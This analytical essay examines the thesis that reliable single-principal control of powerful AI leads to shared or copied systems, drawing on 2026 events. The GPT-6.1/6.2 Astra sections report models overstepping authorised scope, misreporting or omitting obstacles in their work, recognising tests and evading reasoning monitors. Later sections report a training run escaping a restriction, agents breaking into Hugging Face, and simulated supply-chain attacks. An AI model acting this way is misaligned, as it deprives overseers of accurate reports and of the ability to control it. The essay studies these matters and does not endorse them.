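# Whether powerful AI systems will become shared or copied once one person can reliably direct one system

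## The claim that one controllable system leads to many

The multiplicity thesis is the prediction that once someone can make one powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably do what one person or organisation wants, other people will soon have reasons to seek a share of control over it or to build more systems like it. A single company or government will control such technology only briefly if they succeed, but could do so for a long time otherwise.

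Andrew Critch and David Krueger named the thesis in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which examines how each of twenty-nine lines of technical research might lower the risk of human extinction. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The thesis takes up about a page. Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had focused on one person instructing one machine. Critch and Krueger used the thesis to argue that this situation would not last long, and that research on situations with more people or machines should therefore start early.

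*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already treated the choice between one system and several as a dilemma. A single system would have absolute power over humanity and tempt its owners to abuse that power, while several systems might compete in ways that end very badly for some people. In that account, institutions build separate systems when they cannot negotiate a shared one. Critch and Krueger think the pressures to share and to copy can operate at the same time.

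### Counting principals and systems

Critch and Krueger describe every relation between people and AI systems as delegation. People want something done, and they hand the task to a machine. Doing this well takes three abilities on the human side: understanding what the system will do, telling it what to do, and stopping or overriding it when the instructions fail. The party that delegates is the principal, meaning the person, or the institution acting as one person, whose instructions the system follows. (Critch and Krueger write "human stakeholder".)

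*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* sorts delegation into four cases by the number of human principals and the number of AI systems, with the number of principals given first. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch recalls that he began using the labels in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018 because his students kept switching between situations without noticing. A woman who has one program answer her mail is an example of single/single delegation. A warehouse owner who uses a dozen picking robots is an example of single/multi. Two business partners whose bookkeeping program pays a bill only after both have typed a password are an example of multi/single. Two self-driving cars that meet at a junction, each serving its own passenger, are an example of multi/multi. Critch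 later added cases with no human principal in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, but the multiplicity thesis starts from one principal and one system.

An institution counts as one principal only while it acts as one. Critch and Krueger's test is whether one could model the institution as a single human from the system's side, and they leave it as an open research question when a real institution passes. The number of principals can therefore change even if the system doesn't. A company whose directors agree is one principal, but it becomes two if the board splits into two factions that send contradictory orders. Conversely, five governments that set up a council, accept binding votes and send one set of instructions are much like a single principal from the system's side.

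Systems are also hard to count. Critch and Krueger treat programs as different systems when they run on separate computing units, physical or virtual, with dense communication within each unit and little between units. A thousand copies in constant contact in one data centre might then count as a thousand systems or as one large one, and Critch and Krueger think both views can be useful.

### Four routes, and what the thesis commits its authors to

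Suppose single/single delegation works for some powerful system, and call the principal who directs it the first holder. Critch and Krueger give four ways in which this arrangement could break up:

- Outsiders see how much the system could do and try to own it or share control of it.
- The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have settled the question beforehand, especially if they doubted they would succeed or had no clear idea how the finished system would work.
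- The creators duplicate the system and sell instances to outside buyers, because there is money in it.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce the ability, for intellectual as well as commercial reasons.

Outside pressure and internal disputes put several principals in control of one system. Sales and imitation then add more systems, which leads to multi/multi delegation. But the number of principals rises only if control is shared. An outsider who buys the whole company, or a state that seizes it, only replaces one principal with another.

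The thesis is worded more cautiously than the list. Critch and Krueger write that "soon after" people find ways for one person to direct one powerful AI system effectively, there will probably be incentives for others to gain a share of control over it "and/or" for its creators or other organisations to reproduce what it can do.

The claim is modest, since it concerns only likely incentives. Because of the "and/or", it would be true even if nobody ever sought a share of control, as long as a few rival laboratories had reason to imitate the system. Critch and Krueger don't specify a timeframe for "soon" or define "powerful", though their example is a "prepotent or near-prepotent" system. They use "prepotent" for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. If the first system were already prepotent, even its owner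 could not stop the transformation, so the owner could share at most some influence over its direction.

Critch and Krueger claim more than their argument supports only in two parentheses. After the incentive to share control, they add "yielding a multiplicity of engaging human stakeholders", and after the incentive to replicate, "yielding a multiplicity of AI systems". An incentive has these results only if somebody acts on it and nobody with the power to stop them does so.

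In the overview at the start of the same document, they drop this caution and write that any capability letting one human delegate some task to one system is "likely to be replicated many times over". Here they predict replication itself, for any capability, powerful or not. That is hard to dispute for ordinary software, but much less obvious for a system whose owner has unusual reasons, and perhaps unusual means, to keep it to himself.

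Critch makes an even stronger claim in the interview. He calls it a "nearly inevitable eventuality" that any powerful technology will have multiple instances, and he calls a single system that does not very soon have copies or competitors a "fanciful unrealistic scenario". His reason is that people copy and modify whatever technology they make. One objection is that the first system could be so powerful that its owner prevents anyone else from building another. Critch grants that this is logically valid but calls it crazy "politically and socially".

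Two other remarks in the interview make the near-inevitability look weaker. Critch says that he both predicts and encourages the prevention of extreme concentrations of power, so part of what sounds like a forecast is an appeal to his listeners. He also allows for an exception, saying that militarised AI could bring "a massive centralization of power" and that whether the world prevents this is "a big if".

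The thesis has a weak form, that incentives to share or copy will probably exist, and a strong form, that there will almost certainly be many systems. The weak form is difficult to refute, because an incentive exists wherever somebody stands to gain. Critch and Krueger needed only the weak form. They conclude that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers, and a fair chance of needing them justifies that. They do not claim to know whether many principals with many systems would get along. As a hopeful example, they mention the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists found that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer. As a worrying one, they mention the "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from competing stock-trading programs. A reader who wants to know who will hold the power needs something closer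 to the strong form, which requires a good deal more support.

### What "many" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether AI will be one or many comes from counting different things. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), for example, is about the number of AIs. It contrasts a world with a single dominant AI with one that has a fairly stable mixture of competing and cooperating AIs, or even a population that copies itself up to the limit of the available energy. The number of AIs does not determine how many people, if any, control them, so four outcomes need to be distinguished.

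| Outcome | Whose instructions count | Who can cut the others off |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, many copies | The holder's | There is nobody else to cut off |
| Many users, one controller | The users', within limits the controller sets | The controller |
| One system under shared control | Those of several principals | It depends on the rules they agreed |
| Several independent holders | Each holder's, for its own system | Nobody, by virtue of owning a system |

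A company that runs ten thousand copies of its system in its own data centres has a multiplicity of AI systems. The system's creators have replicated its capability, as Critch and Krueger describe. But every copy follows the same principal, and the company may be in a stronger position relative to everyone else than before. Read literally, Critch's "multiple instances" would include this case, although he also speaks of competitors.

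Customers with access are in a different position, because someone else still controls the system and can withdraw their permission to use it. Critch's own example of how power spreads involves this kind of access. He imagines OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, selling Microsoft a service that reads ten thousand customer emails a day and summarises what the customers want. He argues that the customers are then responsible for what they ask, Microsoft for what it provides, and OpenAI for the summaries. That seems right about responsibility, but if OpenAI ended the contract, Microsoft would have nothing left to run. The arrangement counts as multi/multi in the grid of four cases, since several parties delegate to several machines, but the grid has no way to show that one party can cut off the others' access.

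Microsoft's position would change if it had the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Critch and Krueger's phrase about creators who "duplicate and sell instances" covers both buyers who receive the weights and buyers who only rent time on the seller's machines, but only those who receive the weights become holders.

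Shared control means that two or more principals each have a say in what one system is told to do. Using the system or profiting from it is not enough, so an investor who collects dividends but has no vote shares only the income. How much control each principal has depends on the rules for making decisions. Critch and Krueger consider a committee that can shut a system down only by unanimous agreement, which lets a single member who likes what the system is doing keep it running against everyone else's wishes. They also consider a committee in which any member can order a shutdown alone, so a single member who dislikes what the system is doing can stop it. If one bloc always wins a committee's votes, members outside that bloc have almost no control.

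Independent holders, finally, each have a system that the others cannot withdraw. They may have copied the original or built an equivalent from scratch.

Read literally, the thesis is compatible with all four outcomes, because creators who copy their system for their own use or to serve paying customers have already replicated it. The version worth debating is that the first holder does not keep sole control. This requires either real shared control or several independent holders.

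### From incentives to several centres of control

The claim that one controllable system leads to many depends on four steps. First, one principal must be able to direct a powerful system reliably. Second, others must then have incentives to share or copy it, and the claim needs a separate argument for why reliability in particular would create those incentives. Third, they must succeed in acting on them. Fourth, their success must leave several centres of control that can continue without the first principal's consent.

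The weak form of the thesis covers only people's incentives to obtain a system. It leaves out whether they can obtain one, which is the step people most easily skip. Many people would gain from a key to the central bank's vault, but almost none of them has one. A rival who does obtain a system may still not be independent. If the system runs only on hardware rented from the first holder, the first holder can cut off the rival's access.

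Suppose, for illustration, that reliable direction is in place and each of the three remaining steps has an 80 percent chance given the one before. The chance of completing all three is then about 51 percent, far from nearly inevitable. Having four routes makes the outcome more likely, because only one has to succeed. If each route had only a 30 percent chance of producing a second centre of control, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76 percent.

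They are not independent, however, because a first holder whose lead keeps growing, or who can stop others from building, could shut out investors, officials and rival laboratories together, and nobody could force it to sell copies. A falling-out among the creators is harder to prevent this way, because they already have access to the system.

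## Why reliable direction might set off sharing and copying

Critch links the spread of powerful AI to reliability mainly because a company can't sell a system that nobody can steer. A customer who asks for one thing and gets another soon stops paying. The system therefore stays in the laboratory until somebody works out how one person can reliably direct it, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. After that the developer has a product, and it may take very little time to go from one person directing one system to many people directing many systems.

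Safety research that teaches machines to follow one person's instructions then has the awkward side effect of helping many people each get such a machine sooner. This is why Critch wants research on many principals and many systems to start early.

Reliability matters for the other routes to sharing and copying too. Outsiders have less reason to press for a vote on what a system should do while it doesn't follow instructions, because the vote would have little effect. The creators can put off deciding what to use the system for as long as it won't do any of the things they might choose. Rival laboratories are at least a partial exception, because a rival that sees great ability in a system that doesn't follow instructions reliably may start building its own at once and hope to work out how to direct it later.

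### When release pays

A small calculation shows how poor reliability could hold a system back, and how a modest improvement could then bring it out suddenly. Let a task done as instructed gain G, let a failure cost L, and let r be the probability that the system does as instructed. The average gain per task is rG − (1 − r)L, so release pays when

r > L/(G + L).

Suppose the developer gains G when the system succeeds at a task and loses 99 times as much when it fails. The developer then gains on average only if the system succeeds more than 99 times in 100. At a success rate of r = 0.98, it loses G per task on average. At r = 0.995, it gains about half of G. An improvement of one and a half percentage points, which might look minor to the engineers, turns a system the developer should keep in-house into one worth running a million times a day.

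How reliable a system must be depends on the job. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, as might be true of a draft letter that the customer reads before sending, a success rate of one in three is enough. If a failure does a million times as much harm, r has to exceed 0.999999. Critch and Krueger are considering near-prepotent systems, for which L could be enormous, so their case requires very high reliability.

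So far every customer has had honest purposes. Now let each user bring one task, and let a share m of users direct the system to cause harm H. These users depend on reliability as well, so the average gain becomes (1 − m)(rG − (1 − r)L) − mrH. As r approaches 1 the failures disappear, and release pays only if

(1 − m)G > mH.

The condition no longer depends on r, so making the system more reliable cannot satisfy it. If m = 0.001 and H = 10,000G, then out of a thousand users, 999 bring a gain of G each and one does damage worth 10,000G, for an average loss of about 9G per user. The developer should withhold this system even though it obeys perfectly. When ordinary failures do little damage, better obedience can increase the loss. With L = G and the same m and H, the average loss grows from 5G at r = 0.5 to about 9G at r = 1.

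A developer who can reliably direct a system can also tell it to refuse some customer requests. With these numbers, release becomes worthwhile again if the system blocks slightly more than 90 percent of harmful requests without turning honest customers away. Vetting customers also works if fewer than about one in ten thousand of those admitted mean harm. Either way, the developer can sell a limited version and keep the unrestricted one, or withhold the model altogether for fear of misuse. Critch's argument therefore explains why reliable direction would make a system saleable, but it doesn't follow that buyers would get everything the first holder has.

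### GPT-6.1 Astra and what came after it

For example, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In tests, the model had gone beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

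This is close to what Critch's argument predicts. OpenAI had a more capable model and customers waiting for it, but held it back because of doubts about whether it would do as instructed. The model was built to handle more complex work with less human assistance, so users would have caught fewer of its mistakes. The average failure would therefore have done more harm, and the calculation would have required a more reliable model.

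Trying to make the model more useful may have contributed to the problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI then had to weigh persistence against unsafe or unauthorised action. For the customer, delegation fails both when an assistant abandons the job and when it breaks into a locked system to finish it, because neither follows instructions. But the consequences of these failures are very different, and a single number r doesn't distinguish between them.

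The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for business customers, which gives both a reason to keep such delays short.

It also isn't clear that OpenAI had solved the problem in the meantime. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the release. On most tests of alignment (whether a system acts on its user's intent), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1, though the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1.

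It may also be hard to measure r accurately. A system that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more reliable than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi expects test results to grow more misleading over time. Developers decide whether to release a system based on the reliability they observe, so they could start selling powerful systems in the mistaken belief that they have solved single-principal delegation.

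Different tests can even rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a buyer who wants to know which one stays within its instructions may get a different answer from each test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays outside its intended scope. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. Such attacks reach a target through software or services that it relies on.

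The shelving gives Critch's argument some support, but it is one decision by one company, made during an unusually tense month. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. A company under that much scrutiny might hold back a model it would have released a year earlier.

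The case also suggests only that unreliable direction can delay a release, which is the first half of the argument. It can't show that reliable direction sets off copying, because OpenAI wasn't the first holder of a system that others still had to copy. By thezvi's account, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were about even on a general index of AI capability that the research group Epoch maintains, and the rival system existed before anyone could claim that one person could reliably direct such a system.

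### Systems sold before they are reliable

Reliable direction can't be necessary for selling a system, then, at least for the systems of 2026. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that overstepped in nearly half the runs of that test. In October 2026, weeks after the shelving, it released its GPT-6 chat model to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. GeekWeek reports that the successor OpenAI offered paying customers in November makes far fewer false statements, so GPT-6 had plenty of room for improvement when it was released.

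This is consistent with the calculation, because most of those people ask for things where failures do little damage. Checking also helps. Suppose a person who costs k per task catches a share c of the failures before they do damage. The average gain is then rG − (1 − r)(1 − c)L − k. With r = 0.9 and L = 99G, an unchecked system loses 9G per task. If the checker catches 99 percent of the failures, the same system brings in about 0.8G minus the cost of checking, so release is profitable as long as a check costs less than that. With human checking, companies can therefore sell a system years before anyone would trust it to work alone.

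Critch and Krueger's thesis survives, since it doesn't rule out incentives to share or copy before single-principal delegation works. The argument about timing fares less well. If companies sell, and rivals match, systems that follow instructions only most of the time, then a solution to single-principal delegation won't start the spread. It will speed up something already under way, and perhaps extend it to jobs that nobody can check. (How quickly rivals match a new capability is a matter of measurement, and the measured lags vary.)

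A defender of Critch could answer that chat assistants are the wrong comparison. Control over AI is worth fighting for because of uses like running a power grid or an army, and nobody would hand those to a system that strays from its instructions one time in a hundred. This is plausible, but it means that AI becomes reliable enough for different uses at different times, not all at once. Systems became reliable enough to draft letters years ago, and may become reliable enough to run a company unsupervised much later.

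Critch himself treats alignment as a matter of degree. In the discussion under one of his 2021 posts, he warned against treating numbers very close to 1 as though they were 1. If a system does the right thing with probability 0.9999 in each of a million independent decisions, the probability that it gets all of them right is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. On that view, single-principal delegation is never completely solved, so it is hard to say when "soon after" it works would be.

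The world already has many principals and many AI systems, which strengthens the case for studying such settings now. It also weakens the worry that progress on single-principal delegation will set off sharing and copying.

### Whether plurality comes first

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) questions whether a single powerful system would come first. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may arise across many agents from the start. There could then be many systems without anyone copying or sharing one.

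A company that wants a new warehouse might use a planning agent from one supplier to draw up the project. That agent passes parts of the work to a legal agent from a second supplier and a purchasing agent from a third, which negotiates with the agents of forty builders. Together these agents can do the whole job, though none could do it alone. No one principal directs all of them, so the case of one principal directing one highly capable system never arises, and solving the problem of reliable direction in that case can't be what sets off sharing or copying.

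A system made of many agents can also be less reliable than each agent in it. If twenty agents work in a chain and each follows its instructions 99 percent of the time, the chain does as intended only about 82 percent of the time, even if nobody's agent is working against anybody else's. Suppliers could therefore reasonably call each agent reliable and sell it long before anyone could reliably direct the whole chain.

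In 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar view as increasingly common. People who held it expected many AI systems specialised for different purposes, rather than a world like today's with one very capable agent added.

Two facts from 2026 count against it, though neither is decisive. First, single models have broad abilities. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as leading in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and professional work, which looks more like general ability collecting in one system than like a patchwork of specialists. Second, products with different names often run on the same model. The makers of the coding agent Devin built GPT-6 Astra into it on launch day, and Microsoft offers the two GPT-6.2 models in its office assistant and its programming assistant. A customer who uses all three products deals with three agents, but OpenAI could withdraw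 its models from all of them.

The suppliers of those agents could turn to Anthropic or another developer, but that is a protection only because rival models exist. Even an economy full of agents would have only one holder if they all ran on one company's model.

### The dispute over what follows

Critch expects companies to make single-principal delegation work because they can't sell without it, and he infers that researchers who care about human survival should put their effort elsewhere. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and the people behind them, which industry has no natural incentive to address. His example is a patient who receives a huge medical bill because nobody filled in an authorisation form. The patient could have checked and the doctor's office could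 have sent the right papers, but because several people are partly to blame, nobody is responsible for preventing the mistake.

Krueger disagrees with his co-author about the first step. He thinks economic incentives will not lead to a good enough solution to single-principal delegation, or not soon enough.

He could be right if other people bear most of the loss from a failure. The release calculation assumed that the developer bears all of it. If the developer bears only a tenth, the bar for L = 99G falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. The developer then has a reason to release a system that fails nine times in a hundred, and much less reason to pay for further improvement. Powerful systems could spread widely while still this unreliable, and the world would face the problems of many principals and systems before solving the problem of one principal and one system.

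Critch has said he would change his mind and tell researchers to go back to single-principal work if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports his view, because it shows that OpenAI is trying. But Krueger doubts that trying will be enough, and the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra is more relevant to that doubt. According to the safety document that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI still released it, with stronger monitoring and containment. On balance, the record of 2026 fits Krueger's view better than Critch's.

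Shah agrees with Krueger on this point but disagrees with Critch about the rest. In 2020 he estimated a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what their principals intend, assuming no extra effort from people concerned with the long-term future. He added that estimates from people who had thought about it a lot ranged from under 1 percent to 80 percent. He gave similar weight to risks from many principals and systems. Critch thinks those risks are far more likely to end in extinction than single-principal risks. Shah finds that less persuasive because governments, regulators and national security agencies would already be working to reduce those risks.

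As examples, Shah cites American institutions providing roads, water and electricity, making sure that children can read, and avoiding nuclear war so far. He thinks humanity has mostly solved such problems through governance and regulation, with little help from technical research. Krueger objected that institutions are failing on climate change. Shah agreed that this counts against his position, but less than Krueger thought.

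Krueger and Shah disagree mainly about speed. Krueger proposed a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah roughly agreed about how badly that would go, but he did not find it persuasive because almost all his reasons for optimism assume no such jump. The time between the first reliable system and the many that follow therefore matters more than either man's general view of government. Regulators can learn from early accidents if they have ten years, but Shah's examples of roads and waterworks offer little reassurance if they have only six months.

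A further objection came in reply to Critch's 2021 post, which imagined companies run by automated chief executives that follow their boards' wishes closely. The boards meet regularly to keep the machines on course, but the meetings slow each company down, so one board after another tells its machine to carry on without them. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and the companies eventually use up what humans need to live.

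Some readers thought the failure Critch described was really a single-principal failure. They asked why a machine that really served its board wouldn't explain to the directors where things were heading. Critch answered that the boards would already have given up those conversations to move faster. On his account, principals can trade away reliability once they have rivals. If that is right, the spread of systems could undo part of the reliability that made it possible.

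One person went further in a reply, asking why humans should work out the means of cooperation in advance. Once one person can reliably direct one system, people could leave the design of cooperative AI to the first such system, even if it is uncooperative. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. The respondent called this argument plausible and asked for more research, which seems about right. A capable system could surely draft better agreements than human officials can.

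But bargains can fail even when people know how to write an agreement. Each principal's system would draft terms that favour its own principal, and somebody with authority would still have to accept them. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle between the boards in his hypothetical. Two companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law even if their systems had drafted the contract well.

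## Pressure for control from outsiders and splits among the creators

In two of the routes that Critch and Krueger describe, more people come to direct a single AI system. In one, outsiders see what the system can do and demand a say in its use. In the other, the people who built it begin to disagree about how to use it. Both routes depend on leverage, because whoever first controls the system has little reason to share control with someone who can neither help nor harm them.

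### What outsiders can use

Governments, investors, large customers and the public want different things from a powerful system and have very different means of getting them. A defence ministry wants the system to follow orders during an operation, a shareholder wants it to earn money, and people who live beside a chemical plant want to be sure the system won't help anyone attack the plant.

| Outsider | Means of pressure | What it can bring |
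|---|---|---|
| Governments | Laws, permits, court orders, contracts and, in the end, force | Anything from a report to the whole company |
| Investors | Shares, and money they can withhold | Income, votes for directors, sometimes a board seat |
| Large customers | Contracts | Favourable terms of use while the contract lasts |
| The public | Elections, lawsuits, bad publicity | Published information, and new laws if enough voters care |

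These gains range roughly from inspection through veto and ownership to joint direction. An inspector can look at the system and report on it. Someone with a veto can block a use or a release. An owner receives profits and votes on who runs the company. Someone with joint direction regularly helps decide what the system does, and the company can't end that arrangement on its own.

Joint direction counts as shared control, but inspection alone doesn't. A veto gives a regulator partial control, because the regulator can stop a release but can't make the system do anything. It can also give the regulator considerable bargaining power. If a company is desperate to release a system, the regulator can ask for something in return, such as a month of the system's time for vaccine research.

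Ownership is hard to place on the scale because its effect depends on how much someone owns. A small shareholder may know less about the system than an inspector does, while someone who buys the whole company replaces the first holder. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at 83 dollars a share, or about 980 million shares. None of those shares entitles its buyer to tell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what to do. Even if the new shareholders could vote together and choose every director, the company would still give the system one set of instructions.

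### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought in 2026 over how the department could use Claude. The department wanted the model for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described the limits more broadly. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

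Anthropic rejected the demand in February. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts and from work its contractors did for it. This gave the Pentagon more leverage than a disappointed customer, who could normally only buy elsewhere.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic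 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm.

The court's reasoning bears on what it means to control a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

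A developer can therefore keep something like a veto over what a customer does with the model, even when the customer runs it on their own premises. The developer exercises most of that veto during training, when it decides what the model will refuse to do. The Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's veto over the Pentagon's own use of Claude, and wasn't asking for a share in Anthropic's decisions about everyone else's use.

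It had not managed to do so by late November. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for war or for the other things Anthropic refused to do. Anthropic kept its terms and, by its own estimate, lost billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon had avoided Anthropic's veto only by not using Claude for those purposes, so its power to exclude Anthropic as a supplier did not let it direct Claude.

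Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November the request was still pending and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

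The Pentagon may win more concessions from the next company. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no developer could keep its safety commitments if every safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose contracts may well concede before any dispute starts. Even then, the Pentagon would gain only more freedom in its own use of the system. The developer would still train it, update it and sell it to others.

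The Pentagon also depended on the Anthropic models it was trying to exclude, which gave it less leverage than its budget suggests. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that US forces used the models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

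In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both were responding to public worry, which had grown after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies carried out their pledges quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive access to Anthropic's internal systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic may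 require narrow redactions in what they publish, but it can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators fewer privileges. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers and is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the training or controls meant to govern their behavior. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security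 or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff the team can speak to.

If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

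Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to colleagues on a list and couldn't read office messages would learn much less than other employees do.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, but both programmes only allow inspection, and the companies choose who inspects them. Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a training run, delay a release or give the model instructions on the company's behalf.

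Inspection can still help others use the powers they have. A regulator can't block a dangerous release if nobody outside the company knows it is dangerous. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A court that finds against a company can order it to change its practices, and a published assessment may supply some of the evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to keep inspectors away from whatever might hurt them most.

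### Promises to a president and powers to block

Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its assessment programme is part of keeping its commitments. The accord is voluntary. If a company backs out, the president can point to its public promise, which may be useful to a president who also awards contracts, but the accord doesn't give the government a vote on what the systems do. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord but fails to meet Altman's earlier pledge, so the accord may have required less than that pledge did.

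Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the Union or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

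These powers amount to inspection backed by a veto over one large market. Of the four cases, they come closest to shared control, and a developer that needs European customers may change a model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. But the rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the market. They would constrain a first holder much less if it used a system only in-house, for example to design better chips or trade shares. The Commission also can't instruct the system to do anything.

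None of these cases resulted in joint direction. The evaluators got inspection, the White House got a promise of inspection, the Commission has a limited veto, and the Pentagon lost part of its access while trying to remove another party's veto. Critch and Krueger were right that outsiders would have "strong motivation to seek to own and/or share control", but the outsiders of 2026, some of which had armies and courts, mostly obtained information and the power to refuse.

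A supporter of the multiplicity thesis could reply that none of the systems of 2026 was powerful enough to justify more than inspectors, and that a government wouldn't settle for inspectors if a model could win a war or run most of an economy. That is fair, but such a government might want the whole system, and then the number of holders wouldn't increase.

### When a state takes the system over

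A state can control a powerful AI without building it. Its police can enter the data centre, and a company that moves abroad only comes under another government's police. If the state takes everything and dismisses the owners, the system still has one holder.

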